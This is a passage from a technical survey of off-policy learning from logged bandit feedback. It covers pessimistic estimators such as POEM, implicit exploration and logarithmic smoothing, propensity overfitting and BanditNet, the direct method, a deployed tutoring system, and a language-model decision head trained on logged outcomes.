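The last term is the same for every policy, so only the estimate and its variance affect the ranking. The constants are too large to use directly. With two candidates, M = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound for "always B" after 1,000 records is about −1.04, although no policy can have a value below zero. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore keep the form of the bound, drop the constants and choose the policy that maximises

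V̂_M(π) − λ √( S²(π) / n ),

where the analyst tunes λ on held-out records. The square root is the standard error of the estimate.

With λ = 2 and a cap too high to have any effect, the lucky rare action's score falls from 1.0 to 0.11, while A's falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. A rare action now needs eight successes to beat A, which happens in about 2% of logs. In the original example, B's score falls from 0.70 to 0.54, and B is still chosen.

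The choice of zero point for the rewards also matters. If a success has a reward of 0 and a failure has a reward of −1, a policy that avoids every recorded action gets an estimate of 0 with no variance, which is the best possible score. Swaminathan and Joachims shift the rewards so that the worst outcome counts as zero, which gives a policy that avoids the recorded actions the lowest score instead.

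Their algorithm, POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models), applies this rule to policies of the form π(y | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ lists features of the context and action and θ holds the adjustable parameters. Training on small batches of records requires an objective that is a sum over records, but the square root of the variance is not such a sum. At the start of each pass through the data, POEM therefore replaces the square root with an upper bound that is a sum over records and equals the square root at the current θ. It then uses the resulting objective to update θ during that pass.

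Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four datasets in which each item can have several labels, such as a news article with several topics. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the correct labels and sampled its guesses for the training items. The feedback for each guess was the number of wrong labels, but not which labels were wrong. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test item.

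| | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.543 | 5.547 | 3.445 | 1.463 |
| Clipped weighting, no penalty | 1.193 | 4.635 | 2.808 | 0.921 |
| POEM | 1.168 | 4.480 | 2.197 | 0.918 |
| Supervised training on correct labels | 0.659 | 2.822 | 1.189 | 0.222 |

When training used the whole log at once, weighting alone achieved most of the improvement on three of the four datasets. The variance penalty cut the remaining errors by 3% or less on those three and by 22% on the fourth, TMC. When training used small batches, the penalty cut errors by 2% to 25%. POEM's advantage was statistically significant on all four datasets with both kinds of training. However, when Swaminathan and Joachims made the logging policy almost deterministic, POEM did no better than always giving that policy's most probable answer.

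### Why subtracting a margin works

The variance penalty is an example of pessimism, and one short argument covers most methods of this kind. Suppose that every estimate V̂(π) lies within a margin B(π) of the true value, where the margin may be wide for some policies and narrow for others. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest V̂(π) − B(π), and let π′ be any comparator in the class. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − B(π̂), because the estimate minus the margin never exceeds the true value;

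V̂(π̂) − B(π̂) ≥ V̂(π′) − B(π′), because π̂ has the highest score;

V̂(π′) − B(π′) ≥ V(π′) − 2B(π′), because the comparator's estimate is at most B(π′) too low.

Together these show that the regret V(π′) − V(π̂) is at most 2B(π′).

Without the subtraction, the same steps give a regret of up to B(π′) + B(π̂). Here π̂ is the policy with the highest estimated value, and noise tends to favor policies with wide margins. Subtracting the margin removes B(π̂) from the bound, so the log needs to cover only the comparator, a condition called single-policy coverage. The argument holds for all comparators at once, so if the log barely covers the best policy but covers a slightly worse one well, the learned policy will be nearly as good as the slightly worse one.

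Pessimism has an advantage in problems where the log covers a good policy well, but it is not the best choice on every measure. Gabbianelli and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Xiao and co-authors that, for bandits without contexts, rules that pick the highest estimate, and even rules that favour uncertain actions, achieve the same optimal rate as pessimistic ones in the worst case over all problems.

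### The coverage ratio

Wang and colleagues looked for a margin that is easier to compute than a variance. They use what Gabbianelli and colleagues call the policy coverage ratio:

C(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) / μ(a | x) ].

In the running example, "always A" has a coverage ratio of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and "always B" has a ratio of 10. Copying the logging policy gives 2, because each of the two actions contributes 1.

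Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple c of this ratio from the weighted estimate. This is the same as lowering each action's reward by c/μ(a | x), so existing supervised classification software can find the best policy. The variance penalty does not allow this, and it also rules out policies that training cannot adjust smoothly, such as those that choose the action a regression model rates highest.

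The experiments compared the penalties on logs simulated from four classification datasets, with 24 combinations of log size, logging policy, number of actions and type of feedback. The coverage penalty did better than no penalty in 99.5% of the conditions, with a median improvement of 11.7%. The variance penalty had a median improvement of 19.1% in the set-ups where it could run, but training took about ten times as long. In one test on recognising letters, the average loss was 0.455 without a penalty, 0.324 with the variance penalty and 0.316 with the coverage penalty.

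The theory behind the coverage penalty has a serious gap. Apart from constants, its regret bound is

C(π′) √( log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + log(|Π|/δ) / (α n),

where α is the smallest propensity of any action in any context. The first term depends only on the comparator, but the second becomes infinite if the logging policy gave a single action zero probability in a single context. Theorists call the requirement that α be well above zero uniform coverage, or uniform overlap. Few real logs meet it.

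Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, weakened the requirement for policies that take one fixed action in each context. As Gabbianelli and colleagues summarise the result, the regret is of order

√( log(|Π| n) / (α′ n) ) · ( log(1/δ) )^(3/2),

where α′ is the smallest propensity of the comparator's own action. The other actions may be as rare as they like. To prove this, Jin and colleagues developed a new inequality that needs a limit on the average cube of the weights instead of a limit on the largest weight. But the bound still becomes infinite if there is one context in which the comparator's action never had a chance of appearing.

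### Implicit exploration

Gabbianelli and colleagues remove this last requirement with a small change to the weighted estimator. They add a constant γ to every propensity:

Ṽ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) rᵢ / (pᵢ + γ).

The name "implicit exploration" comes from work on online bandits, where adding γ has the same effect as if the logging policy had tried every action a little more often. Adding γ also caps each record's weight at 1/γ.

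The estimate is too low on average, and the size of the bias follows from the unbiasedness proof for plain weighting. There, μ cancelled exactly. Here it leaves the factor μ/(μ + γ), which equals 1 − γ/(μ + γ). Averaging over contexts and actions gives

The estimate Ṽ(π) of a policy's value satisfies E[ Ṽ(π) ] = V(π) − γ C_γ(π), where C_γ(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) / (μ(a | x) + γ) ]. Here V(π) is the true value of policy π, μ is the policy that collected the data, r(x, a) is the expected reward for action a in context x, and γ > 0 is a smoothing constant. When rewards are nonnegative, the estimate is therefore never too high on average, and it tends to be furthest below the true value for policies that favor actions μ rarely took.

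The subtracted amount is a margin like the one in the pessimism argument, but it is built into the estimator. It is larger for policies that favour rare actions. C_γ is a smoothed version of the coverage ratio C(π). It never exceeds C(π), and it stays at or below 1/γ even when a propensity is zero.

The algorithm simply chooses the policy with the highest Ṽ. Theorem 1 of Gabbianelli and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret against any comparator π′ in a finite class is at most

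log(2|Π|/δ) / (γ n) + 2γ C_γ(π′).

Setting γ = √( log(2|Π|/δ) / n ) turns this into

( 2C_γ(π′) + 1 ) √( log(2|Π|/δ) / n ).

The bound does not contain a minimum propensity. If the comparator's action has zero propensity in 1% of contexts, those contexts add at most 0.02 to the regret, because the γ in the denominator cancels the γ in front.

The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately because they arise differently. In the example with 20 rare actions, one extra success raises a plain weighted estimate by 0.2. No single record can lower it by more than 0.0004, because a record contributes 0.4/1,000 on average and never less than zero. Earlier proofs used inequalities that allow for equally large errors in both directions, so their bounds depended on the largest possible weight and therefore on the minimum propensity.

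To bound overestimates, let z = π(a | x) r / (μ(a | x) + γ) be the contribution of one record. A standard inequality for logarithms gives exp(2γz) ≤ 1 + 2γ w r. Plain weighting is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages 1 + 2γV(π), which is at most exp(2γV(π)). Multiplying over n independent records and applying Markov's inequality bounds the probability that Ṽ(π) exceeds V(π) by more than ε by exp(−2γnε). Allowing each policy a failure probability of δ/(2|Π|) gives a margin of log(2|Π|/δ)/(2γn). This margin is the same for every policy, so subtracting it would not change which policy ranks first.

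If the contributions are never negative and their average square is bounded, the estimator underestimates a policy's value by at most the same margin plus 2γC_γ(π). The second term varies between policies, but the regret bound includes it only for the comparator.

### The price of caution

In the running example, take "always A" and "always B" as the two candidates and let δ = 0.05. With 1,000 records, the theorem's γ is √( log(80) / 1,000 ) = 0.066. If each action appears and succeeds exactly as often as expected, the estimates are

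A: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.066) = 0.466,

B: 0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 + 0.066) = 0.421.

The method therefore picks A, the worse action, with a regret of 0.20. Adding γ lowers A's estimated value by about 7% and B's by about 40%. As the log grows, γ shrinks, and the method picks B once there are about 1,950 records. With 1,000 records, plain weighting would already pick B in about 99% of logs.

The same caution helps with the 20 rare actions. There are now 21 candidates and γ is 0.082, so a success of a rare action has a weight of 11.5 instead of the earlier 200. Five lucky successes give an estimate of 0.06, compared with 0.46 for A. The formula cannot distinguish in advance between a good rare action like B and a bad one, so protecting against the bad ones delays the discovery of B.

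The guarantee is even more conservative. At 1,000 records, the theorem bounds the regret against "always B" at 0.62, which is uninformative because the largest possible regret is 0.20. It takes about 19,000 records for the bound to fall below 0.20, which guarantees that the method picks B. As with counterfactual risk minimisation, an analyst would normally tune the constant.

Gabbianelli and colleagues tested how much the tuning matters on a dataset of a million printed letters, using logging policies that ranged from nearly random to nearly deterministic, with some propensities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When the logging policy usually picked the right letter, implicit exploration did well over a wide range of γ. The coverage penalty of Wang and colleagues was much more fragile, since dividing even a tiny penalty constant by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ produces an enormous deduction. Replacing small propensities with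 a minimum value worked about as well as adding γ. But when the logging policy favoured wrong letters, a larger γ made the learned policy worse because the good actions were rare.

### Logarithmic smoothing

Another way to reduce the price is to shrink large weights more gently. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived a bound for a whole family of modified weighted estimators and then looked for the member with the tightest bound. For non-negative rewards, it is

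V̂_LS(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ) log( 1 + λ wᵢ rᵢ ), with λ > 0.

When λ w r is small, the logarithm is close to λ w r, so the record counts almost in full. When λ w r is large, the logarithm grows slowly but keeps growing, so a huge weight still counts for more than a large one, whereas clipping would treat the two alike. The formula resembles the log-sum-exponential estimator, but it averages logarithms, while that estimator takes the logarithm of an average.

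With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of a given policy is at least V̂_LS(π) − log(1/δ)/(λn). Sakhi and colleagues prove a slightly tighter bound, which is never looser than the one for implicit exploration with γ = λ/2. The margin is again the same for every policy, so we pick the policy with the highest estimate. For choosing among a finite set of policies, they recommend λ = √( 2 log(2|Π|/δ) / n ), which is 0.094 in the running example with 1,000 records. The estimates are then 0.476 for A and 0.494 for B, so this method picks B. It needs about 720 records to do so, compared with 1,950 for implicit exploration.

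The gain was smaller in tests of the bounds themselves. Sakhi and colleagues measured the gap between each bound and the true value, as a fraction of that value, on logs simulated from the kropt classification dataset.

| Records | Variance-based bound | Implicit exploration | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.362 |
| 2,048 | 0.441 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| 16,384 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.035 |

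Most of the progress since the bound behind POEM thus came with implicit exploration.

A second experiment, closer to an analyst's real decision, used each method to choose among a faulty logging policy, an ideal policy and two policies learned from the log in 110 simulated cases. Plain and self-normalised weighting sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy. The pessimistic methods never did, though they missed the best policy more often when their bounds were loose. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalised weighting.

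### Classes with infinitely many policies

All these guarantees contain log|Π|, which is infinite for a class of policies with continuously adjustable parameters. Covering numbers can handle this case, but PAC-Bayesian bounds often give tighter results in practice. The analyst fixes a prior, a probability distribution P over policies, before seeing the data. The learning algorithm outputs another distribution Q, and the learned policy draws a rule from Q each time it acts. The bound then replaces log|Π| with KL(Q ‖ P), which measures how far Q is from P. If P is uniform over a finite class and Q puts all its probability on one policy, KL(Q ‖ P) equals log|Π|.

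For implicit exploration, Gabbianelli and colleagues prove that the regret against any comparator distribution Q′ is at most

( KL(Q′ ‖ P) + log(1/δ) ) / (γ n) + 2γ C_γ(Q′),

where C_γ(Q′) is the average of C_γ over the policies in Q′. The algorithm that achieves this multiplies the prior probability of each policy by exp(2γ n Ṽ(π)) and rescales. A comparator is easy to match if it is near the prior and the log covers it well.

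The logging policy is a natural prior because it existed before the data it generated. London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, centre the prior on the logging policy's parameters, θ₀. The bound then leads to a simple penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖², the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the old ones. On simulated logs from two image datasets, this penalty was competitive with POEM's variance penalty and faster to train. If the logging policy is unknown, they fit a model to the recorded actions, ignoring the rewards, and use its parameters as θ₀, which barely reduced performance.

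London and Sandler's penalty resembles the KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning. Unlike the KL coefficient β, however, the coefficient in their derivation shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a policy may move further from the logging policy as the amount of data grows.

Sakhi and colleagues combined a version of logarithmic smoothing with a PAC-Bayesian bound and trained policies to maximise the guaranteed value. On average over 200 simulated cases, the policies were guaranteed 26% of the possible improvement over the logging policy and achieved 37%. Implicit exploration produced policies that were about as good but had weaker guarantees.

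### Pessimism about a reward model

The methods so far make no assumption about how rewards depend on contexts and actions. A reward model can also be pessimistic. In the simplest case, with few contexts and actions, one counts the successes of each action and subtracts a margin that depends on n(x, a), the number of times the log contains action a in context x:

r̂(x, a) − c √( log(K/δ) / n(x, a) ),

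where K is the number of context–action pairs and c is a constant. The policy takes the action with the highest lower bound in each context.

In the running example, K = 2 and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives c = 1/√2. With 900 trials of A and 100 of B, the lower bounds are 0.45 and 0.56, so the rule picks B. It would pick B once there were about 205 records. Much of the disadvantage of implicit exploration therefore came from using weights, which don't account for how often B actually appeared, and only part came from caution.

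Counting fails when contexts rarely repeat. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) instead assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, r(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ. The method estimates θ by least squares and builds a confidence set around the estimate, a region that contains the true θ with high probability. A policy's pessimistic value is its value under the worst θ in that region. The region is wide in directions that the recorded features rarely covered, so policies that depend on those directions get low pessimistic values. An action that never appeared in the log can still score well if its features resemble combinations of the recorded features.

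The guarantee depends on the shape of the region. A region that limits the total squared error in θ, after adjusting for how the features vary in the data, matches an earlier method called Bellman-consistent pessimism. Li and colleagues show that limiting the largest single error instead gives a regret bound at least as good for every problem, apart from logarithmic factors. With few contexts and actions, limiting the largest error reduces to the counting rule above.

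Gabbianelli and colleagues note that it is unclear how sensitive these methods are to nonlinear rewards. A confidence set measures uncertainty about θ assuming the model is correct, so it can become very small even when the model is wrong.

### A deployed system

Most of the evidence above comes from classification datasets converted into bandit logs. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a use with real logs and a live test. The CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit, runs free online science courses. When a student answers a practice question wrongly, the system shows help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, and the student tries again. Most questions have three to seven help options.

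For several months the system chose among the options uniformly at random, which produced about 23.8 million records from a million students. Under uniform logging, every policy has the same coverage ratio, equal to the number of options, so no option could look good merely because the log contained few trials of it. Schmucker and colleagues restricted the analysis to questions with at least 100 records per option, which left 10,210 questions and 43,355 options.

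Noise still misled them when they optimised the outcomes they cared about most. One was the student's estimated ability at the end of the session, which depends on many later questions. The option that looked best for this outcome in one part of the data was often not the best in another. The correctness of the student's second attempt was a much less noisy measure. On the biology questions, the average gap between the best and worst options was about half a standard deviation for the second attempt and about a sixth of a standard deviation for ability. Detecting a gap a third as large takes roughly nine times as many records.

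Their remedy was an algorithm that defaults, for each question, to the option that is best for the second attempt, whose benefit is better measured. It also computes a combined score, with a weight of 0.4 on the second attempt and 0.6 on ability. It switches to the option with the highest combined score only if a statistical test shows that this score is significantly higher than the default's. The algorithm subtracts no margin from the estimates, but the test serves the same purpose, because a high average on a noisy measure is not enough for an option to be chosen.

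Schmucker and colleagues then compared the learned policies with random choice in more than 166,000 live practice sessions.

| Course | Second attempt correct, random → learned | Session completed, random → learned |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 67.6% → 71.2% |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 60.8% → 65.1% |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 50.9% → 53.5% |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 44.1% → 47.6% |
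| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 58.1% → 60.4% |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 47.5% → 48.6% |

Second attempts improved in every course, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Completion rose by 1 to 4 points, although the rise in physics was within the margin of error. Random choice is a weak baseline, since it often shows unhelpful material. An offline comparison on 1,175 biology questions used a stronger baseline, always showing the lesson paragraph. The estimated success rate on the second attempt was 67.3% for the learned policy and 61.5% for the paragraph.

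For each question, the deployed policies show every student the same option. Schmucker and colleagues also tried to personalise the choice, using features such as ability and response times. Among about 7,500 options, they found only three for which personalising significantly improved second attempts and one for which it improved ability. They suggest that writing better hints would help students more than a more complex policy. However, most of the questions tested recall, and differences between students may matter more for questions that require deeper understanding.

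## What goes wrong when the policy is a neural network

The guarantees for weighted learning weaken as the class of candidate policies grows, and the class represented by a large neural network is enormous. Such a network can fit almost any assignment of actions to the contexts in its training data. Large networks still tend to do well on new examples in ordinary supervised learning, but with logged feedback they can fail even when the rewards contain no noise and no importance weight is large.

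### Overfitting to the logged actions

Suppose a context x appears once in the log, with action a, propensity p and a reward of 0.2. The record adds 0.2 × π(a | x)/p to the sum that weighted learning maximises. If the policy is flexible enough to set its probabilities for x separately from all other contexts, this term is largest when π(a | x) = 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward changes the term to −0.3 × π(a | x)/p, which is largest when π(a | x) = 0. Subtracting a constant cannot change which action is best, yet the trained policy switches from always taking the logged action in x to never taking it. The record supports neither policy, because it doesn't show how the other actions would have done. The propensity doesn't affect either result, because it scales the term without changing where the maximum is.

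If each of the 1,000 records in the running example has a different context, each of the 450 successes of A has a weight of 1/0.9 and each of the 70 successes of B has a weight of 1/0.1. A policy that repeats the logged action after every success then has an estimated value of (450/0.9 + 70/0.1) / 1,000 = 1.2, an impossible success rate of 120%. In those 520 contexts it chooses A 87% of the time, although B is the better action. Weighted learning therefore gives the same result as imitating the successful records, the method that importance weights were meant to improve on.

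Swaminathan and Joachims named this problem propensity overfitting. The average weight should be close to 1, so the average here, which is at least 1.2, is a warning sign. Their example has k contexts and k actions. The logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and the reward is 2 for the right action and 1 for any other. No policy has a value above 2, but if each context in the log appears only once, a policy that repeats the logged actions has an estimated value of at least k.

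They also tested the effect of shifting the rewards, using TMC, a dataset on which they had tested POEM and where each text has up to 22 labels. With all rewards negative, POEM learned to avoid the logged actions. Its average weight was 0.000 and it got 17.3 labels wrong per text, compared with about 11 for random guessing. With all rewards positive, its average weight was 2.8 and it got 2.15 labels wrong. A version of POEM that used the self-normalised estimator had an average weight of 0.94 and got about 2.07 labels wrong under both shifts. It still needed the variance penalty, and got 3.61 wrong without it. These policies were linear models, so the problem does not require a neural network, but more flexible policies have more freedom to exploit it. Degenerate solutions of the same kind appear in machine translation, where the action is a whole sentence.

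### BanditNet

The self-normalised estimator is hard to use with neural networks, which learn from small batches of records. Its gradient is

∇V̂_SN = Σᵢ ∇wᵢ (rᵢ − V̂_SN) / Σᵢ wᵢ,

and each term depends on totals over the whole log. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, found a way around this, which they called BanditNet.

Let S be the average weight of the policy with the highest self-normalised estimate. Among policies whose average weight is S, the self-normalised estimate is just the plain weighted estimate divided by S. The same policy therefore maximises the plain estimate under the constraint that the average weight equals S. The standard way to enforce a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier b:

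(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ − b ( (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ − S ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − b) + b S.

The term b S does not depend on the policy, so dropping it leaves plain weighting with a constant b, called a baseline, subtracted from every reward. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence to doubly robust learning with a reward model that predicts the same value b for every action.

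Nobody knows S or the matching b in advance, so BanditNet tries several baselines. For each one, it trains a network in the usual way, multiplying the gradient of π(aᵢ | xᵢ) by (rᵢ − b)/pᵢ. It then computes the self-normalised estimate of each trained policy and keeps the best. A higher baseline never leads to a higher average weight, so a grid of baselines also explores the possible values of S in order. Each baseline on the grid requires a full training run.

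Joachims and colleagues tested BanditNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A hand-coded logging policy guessed the class of each training image and was wrong 49% of the time. The log recorded whether each guess was right, but not the correct class. As the log grew, the trained network's error on new images fell from 13% to 8.2%, the same as when the network was trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images.

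The baseline mattered a great deal. With a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, baselines between 0 and 0.2 worked well, but a baseline of 1 produced a policy worse than the logging policy. An engineer could choose a baseline of 1 without noticing, because it is equivalent to plain weighting on a log that scores a wrong guess as −1 and a right one as 0.

The theory does not predict this range. The gradient formula above implies that at the exact optimum the matching baseline is the learned policy's own estimated value, which was about 0.9. Joachims and colleagues found that this baseline was far from the best, probably because the baseline also affects how training reaches a solution. At 0.9, a right guess counts for only +0.1 and a wrong one for −0.9, so the network learns mainly what to avoid.

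Self-normalisation does not correspond to the best baseline for evaluating a policy either. The estimator b + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − b) is unbiased for any fixed b. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that in large samples self-normalising has the same error as setting b = V(π), whereas the variance is lowest at

b* = Cov(w, w r) / Var(w).

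For "always B" in the running example, both baselines are 0.70. For a policy that picks A and B equally often, V(π) is 0.60 and b* is 0.725, and using b* instead of V(π) lowers the variance by about 4%. The difference can be much larger when π is far from the logging policy. Gupta and colleagues derive a different baseline for training that minimises the variance of the gradient, and they report faster convergence in simulated recommendation tasks. But Joachims and colleagues doubt that gradient variance is the main difficulty when learning from a fixed log.

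### Why the direct method escapes

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, argue that BanditNet's success depended on its test problem, in which exactly one action per context earns a reward. They split the regret of a learned policy into three parts. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best policy the network can represent. Estimation error is the further loss from having finite data with noisy rewards, even if the log showed the reward of every action. The remainder is bandit error:

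bandit error = E[ V(π_full) − V(π_log) ],

where π_full comes from training with every action's reward visible and π_log from training on the logged actions alone. Bandit error can be negative. If the logging policy was nearly optimal and the rewards are very noisy, copying its actions may work better than learning from the rewards.

"Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models" traces large bandit errors to a property of the training objective. An objective is action-stable at a context if a single prediction is optimal whichever action the logging policy took. Suppose A would pay 0.5 and B would pay 0.7. The direct method fits a reward model, and the prediction "0.5 for A, 0.7 for B" has zero error whether the log contains A or B. The weighted objective is not action-stable here, because the best policy for that record always takes whichever action was logged.

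A baseline of 0.6 would solve the problem here, because a record of A would then push the policy away from A and a record of B would push it towards B. In general, the objective is stable only if r − b is positive for exactly one action, so the baseline has to fall between the best and second-best rewards in every context. Finding such a baseline is generally as hard as learning the rewards. When the correct label has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, any constant between 0 and 1 works, and this is the case in which BanditNet did well.

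The two approaches also have different guarantees. If τ is the smallest propensity, the regret of the direct method is at most

2 √( MSE / τ ),

where MSE is the reward model's mean squared error on new records from the logging policy. Any result showing that large networks predict rewards well therefore carries over to the policy. For weighted learning with two actions, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower bound on the regret in the training contexts themselves, which is τ times the average reward gap between the actions, counting only contexts where the objective is unstable. This bound rises as the logging policy becomes more uniform. More random logging normally makes weighted estimates more reliable, but here the randomness acts like wrong labels.

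More data may not help. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 2, the logging policy picks between them at random, and the learned policy treats each new context like the closest one in the log. The weighted objective makes the learned policy copy whichever action was logged there, so it picks the worse action half the time, however large the log. Choosing actions with a reward model that predicts each action's reward from the closest record of that action would always pick the better one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for neural networks but have not proved them, since a network might generalise well even if it fits the training contexts badly.

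Their experiments suggest that neural networks have the same problem. In a simulated task with two actions and 100 training contexts, they drew the logged actions 20 times while keeping the contexts and rewards fixed. Weighted learning produced very different policies across draws, while the direct method produced nearly the same policy each time. Over 50 separately simulated datasets, weighted learning had substantial bandit error, while the direct method had essentially none.

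They then returned to CIFAR-10 and compared baselines of 0.1 and −0.1. The first gives effective rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, so the objective is stable. The second gives 1.1 and 0.1, so raising the probability of any logged guess improves the objective. This unstable version had a large bandit error. The direct method had the lowest error, although the stable version did about as well on data from the logging policy that Joachims and colleagues had used. Each result comes from a single training run.

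Doubly robust learning is not an easy compromise. It reduces to the direct method if the reward model memorises the logged rewards. Fitting the reward model on a separate part of the log prevents this, but noisy rewards can then make the objective unstable again. Suppose action 1 always has reward 0, and action 2 has reward 1 or −2 with equal probability, for a mean of −0.5. Even with a perfect reward model and uniform logging, a record in which action 2 received reward 1 gives that action a score of −0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 2.5, higher than action 1's score of 0.

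### When a wrong reward model does more harm

The direct method's advantage depends on a reward model that can represent the true rewards. A wrong model can lead to a worse policy than weighted learning would find.

For example, suppose x is 0, 1 or 2 equally often. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while B's average reward is 0.6 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 0 at x = 2. The best policy therefore chooses B at 0 and 1, and A at 2. If the log contains B equally often at each x, a straight line fitted to B's rewards predicts 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The direct method then wrongly chooses A at x = 1, and more data will not correct this. A policy that chooses B whenever x is below some threshold is just as simple as the straight line. Given enough records, weighted learning over such policies would find the best one, because it compares the policies' values and does not need to predict B's rewards.

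London, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, tested the two approaches on four classification datasets converted into bandit logs. They trained both neural networks and boosted trees, which are collections of small decision trees, each added to improve on the ones before. The weighted methods had the option of using a baseline. The table gives the average reward on test data (higher is better).

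| | Covertype | Fashion-MNIST | Scene | TMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.491 | 0.471 | 0.432 | 0.319 |
| Trees, direct method | 0.947 | 0.874 | 0.685 | 0.774 |
| Trees, weighted objective | 0.950 | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.736 |
| Network, direct method | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.764 | 0.779 |
| Network, BanditNet | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.779 | 0.760 |

With trees, the weighted objective beat the direct method on three of the four datasets. With networks, the direct method was clearly ahead on Covertype and TMC, and the differences on the other two datasets were within the margin of error. This fits the argument that flexible models favour the direct method, though the networks had no overall advantage over trees.

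London and colleagues also checked whether the reward model's predictions could have revealed the poor result on Scene. The model predicted an average reward of 0.513 for its own policy and 0.497 for the policy trained with weights. The true values were 0.685 and 0.778, so it underestimated both policies and ranked them in the wrong order. On TMC, where the direct method did better, the predictions were much closer to the true values. Brandfonbrener and colleagues accept that weighted learning may be better when the reward model is small and wrong, when the logs have unmeasured confounding or poor coverage, or when actions are continuous.

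### A small language model that learns from its mistakes

*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) applied the direct method to Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. To choose an option, each model reads a text and a list of lettered options and gives a probability for each one, without writing a response. A system like this, used for instance to route customer messages, may record only whether the option it chose was right.

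A common practice is to fine-tune the model on the choices that turned out right and discard the rest. Yuan's method, chosen-action proper scoring, uses both. If the model gave the chosen option probability p_a and the outcome r was 1 for right or 0 for wrong, training minimises the average of

(r − p_a)².

Training raises the probability of the chosen option if it was right and lowers it if it was wrong. The model's probability for an option therefore also serves as its prediction that the option is right, so this is the direct method without a separate reward model.

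The objective contains no propensities. For any option the logging policy sometimes chooses, the expected squared error is lowest when p_a equals the true probability that the option is right. The logging policy affects how often the option appears in the data but does not change this target. Propensities matter only if the model cannot match all the targets at once, in which case they affect how its errors are distributed across the targets.

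The argument works when exactly one option is right, because the targets then add up to 1, as the model's probabilities must. In the running example, the success rates of A and B add up to 1.2, so no set of choice probabilities could match both. A system with several acceptable actions would need a separate prediction for each one.

Yuan simulated the feedback from two labelled datasets. One contains banking queries with ten options each, and the other contains messages that each express one of six emotions. The logging policy was the starting model with 10% of its probability spread evenly over the options. The table gives the accuracy after training on 5,000 logged choices.

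| | Starting model | Successes only | Yuan's method | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 0.6 billion | 85.1% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Banking, 1.7 billion | 84.8% | 91.3% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Emotion, 0.6 billion | 54.0% | 61.5% | 82.7% | 87.1% |

Training on failures as well as successes beat training on successes alone by 2.6 points on banking queries with the smaller model and by about 21 points on emotions, where more than half of the logged choices were wrong and would usually be discarded. With only 500 banking records, the two methods tied. Part of the banking gain may come from learning an easy rule, because one of the ten options, "other", was never correct and only the failures show this directly.

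Learning from failures also made the model less overconfident. On banking queries, the average gap between the smaller model's confidence and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.8 after training on successes. This matters for a system that acts on confident answers and passes the rest to a person. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, about 6% were wrong after training on successes and 1.4% after Yuan's method, though the model trained with Yuan's method was also confident less often.

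On banking queries, the gap to training on full labels was 1.5 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one. The smaller model's gap did not shrink as the log grew from 500 to 5,000 records. Adding propensity weights to the squared error changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Action-stability does not protect against wrong feedback. When Yuan flipped 30% of the outcomes at random and trained to the end, the smaller model memorised the flipped outcomes and its banking accuracy fell to 73.4%, below the starting model's. Choosing the version that best predicted held-out outcomes limited the drop in accuracy to 4.1 points.

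The same squared error also fails as a reward for the sampled option. Suppose the model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and two wrong options 0.3 and 0.1. With a reward of 1 − (r − p_a)², the right option gets 0.84 and the wrong ones get 0.91 and 0.99, because a low probability is a good forecast for a wrong option. In one run with this reward, accuracy on questions about sentiment strength fell from 63.6% to 11.1%.

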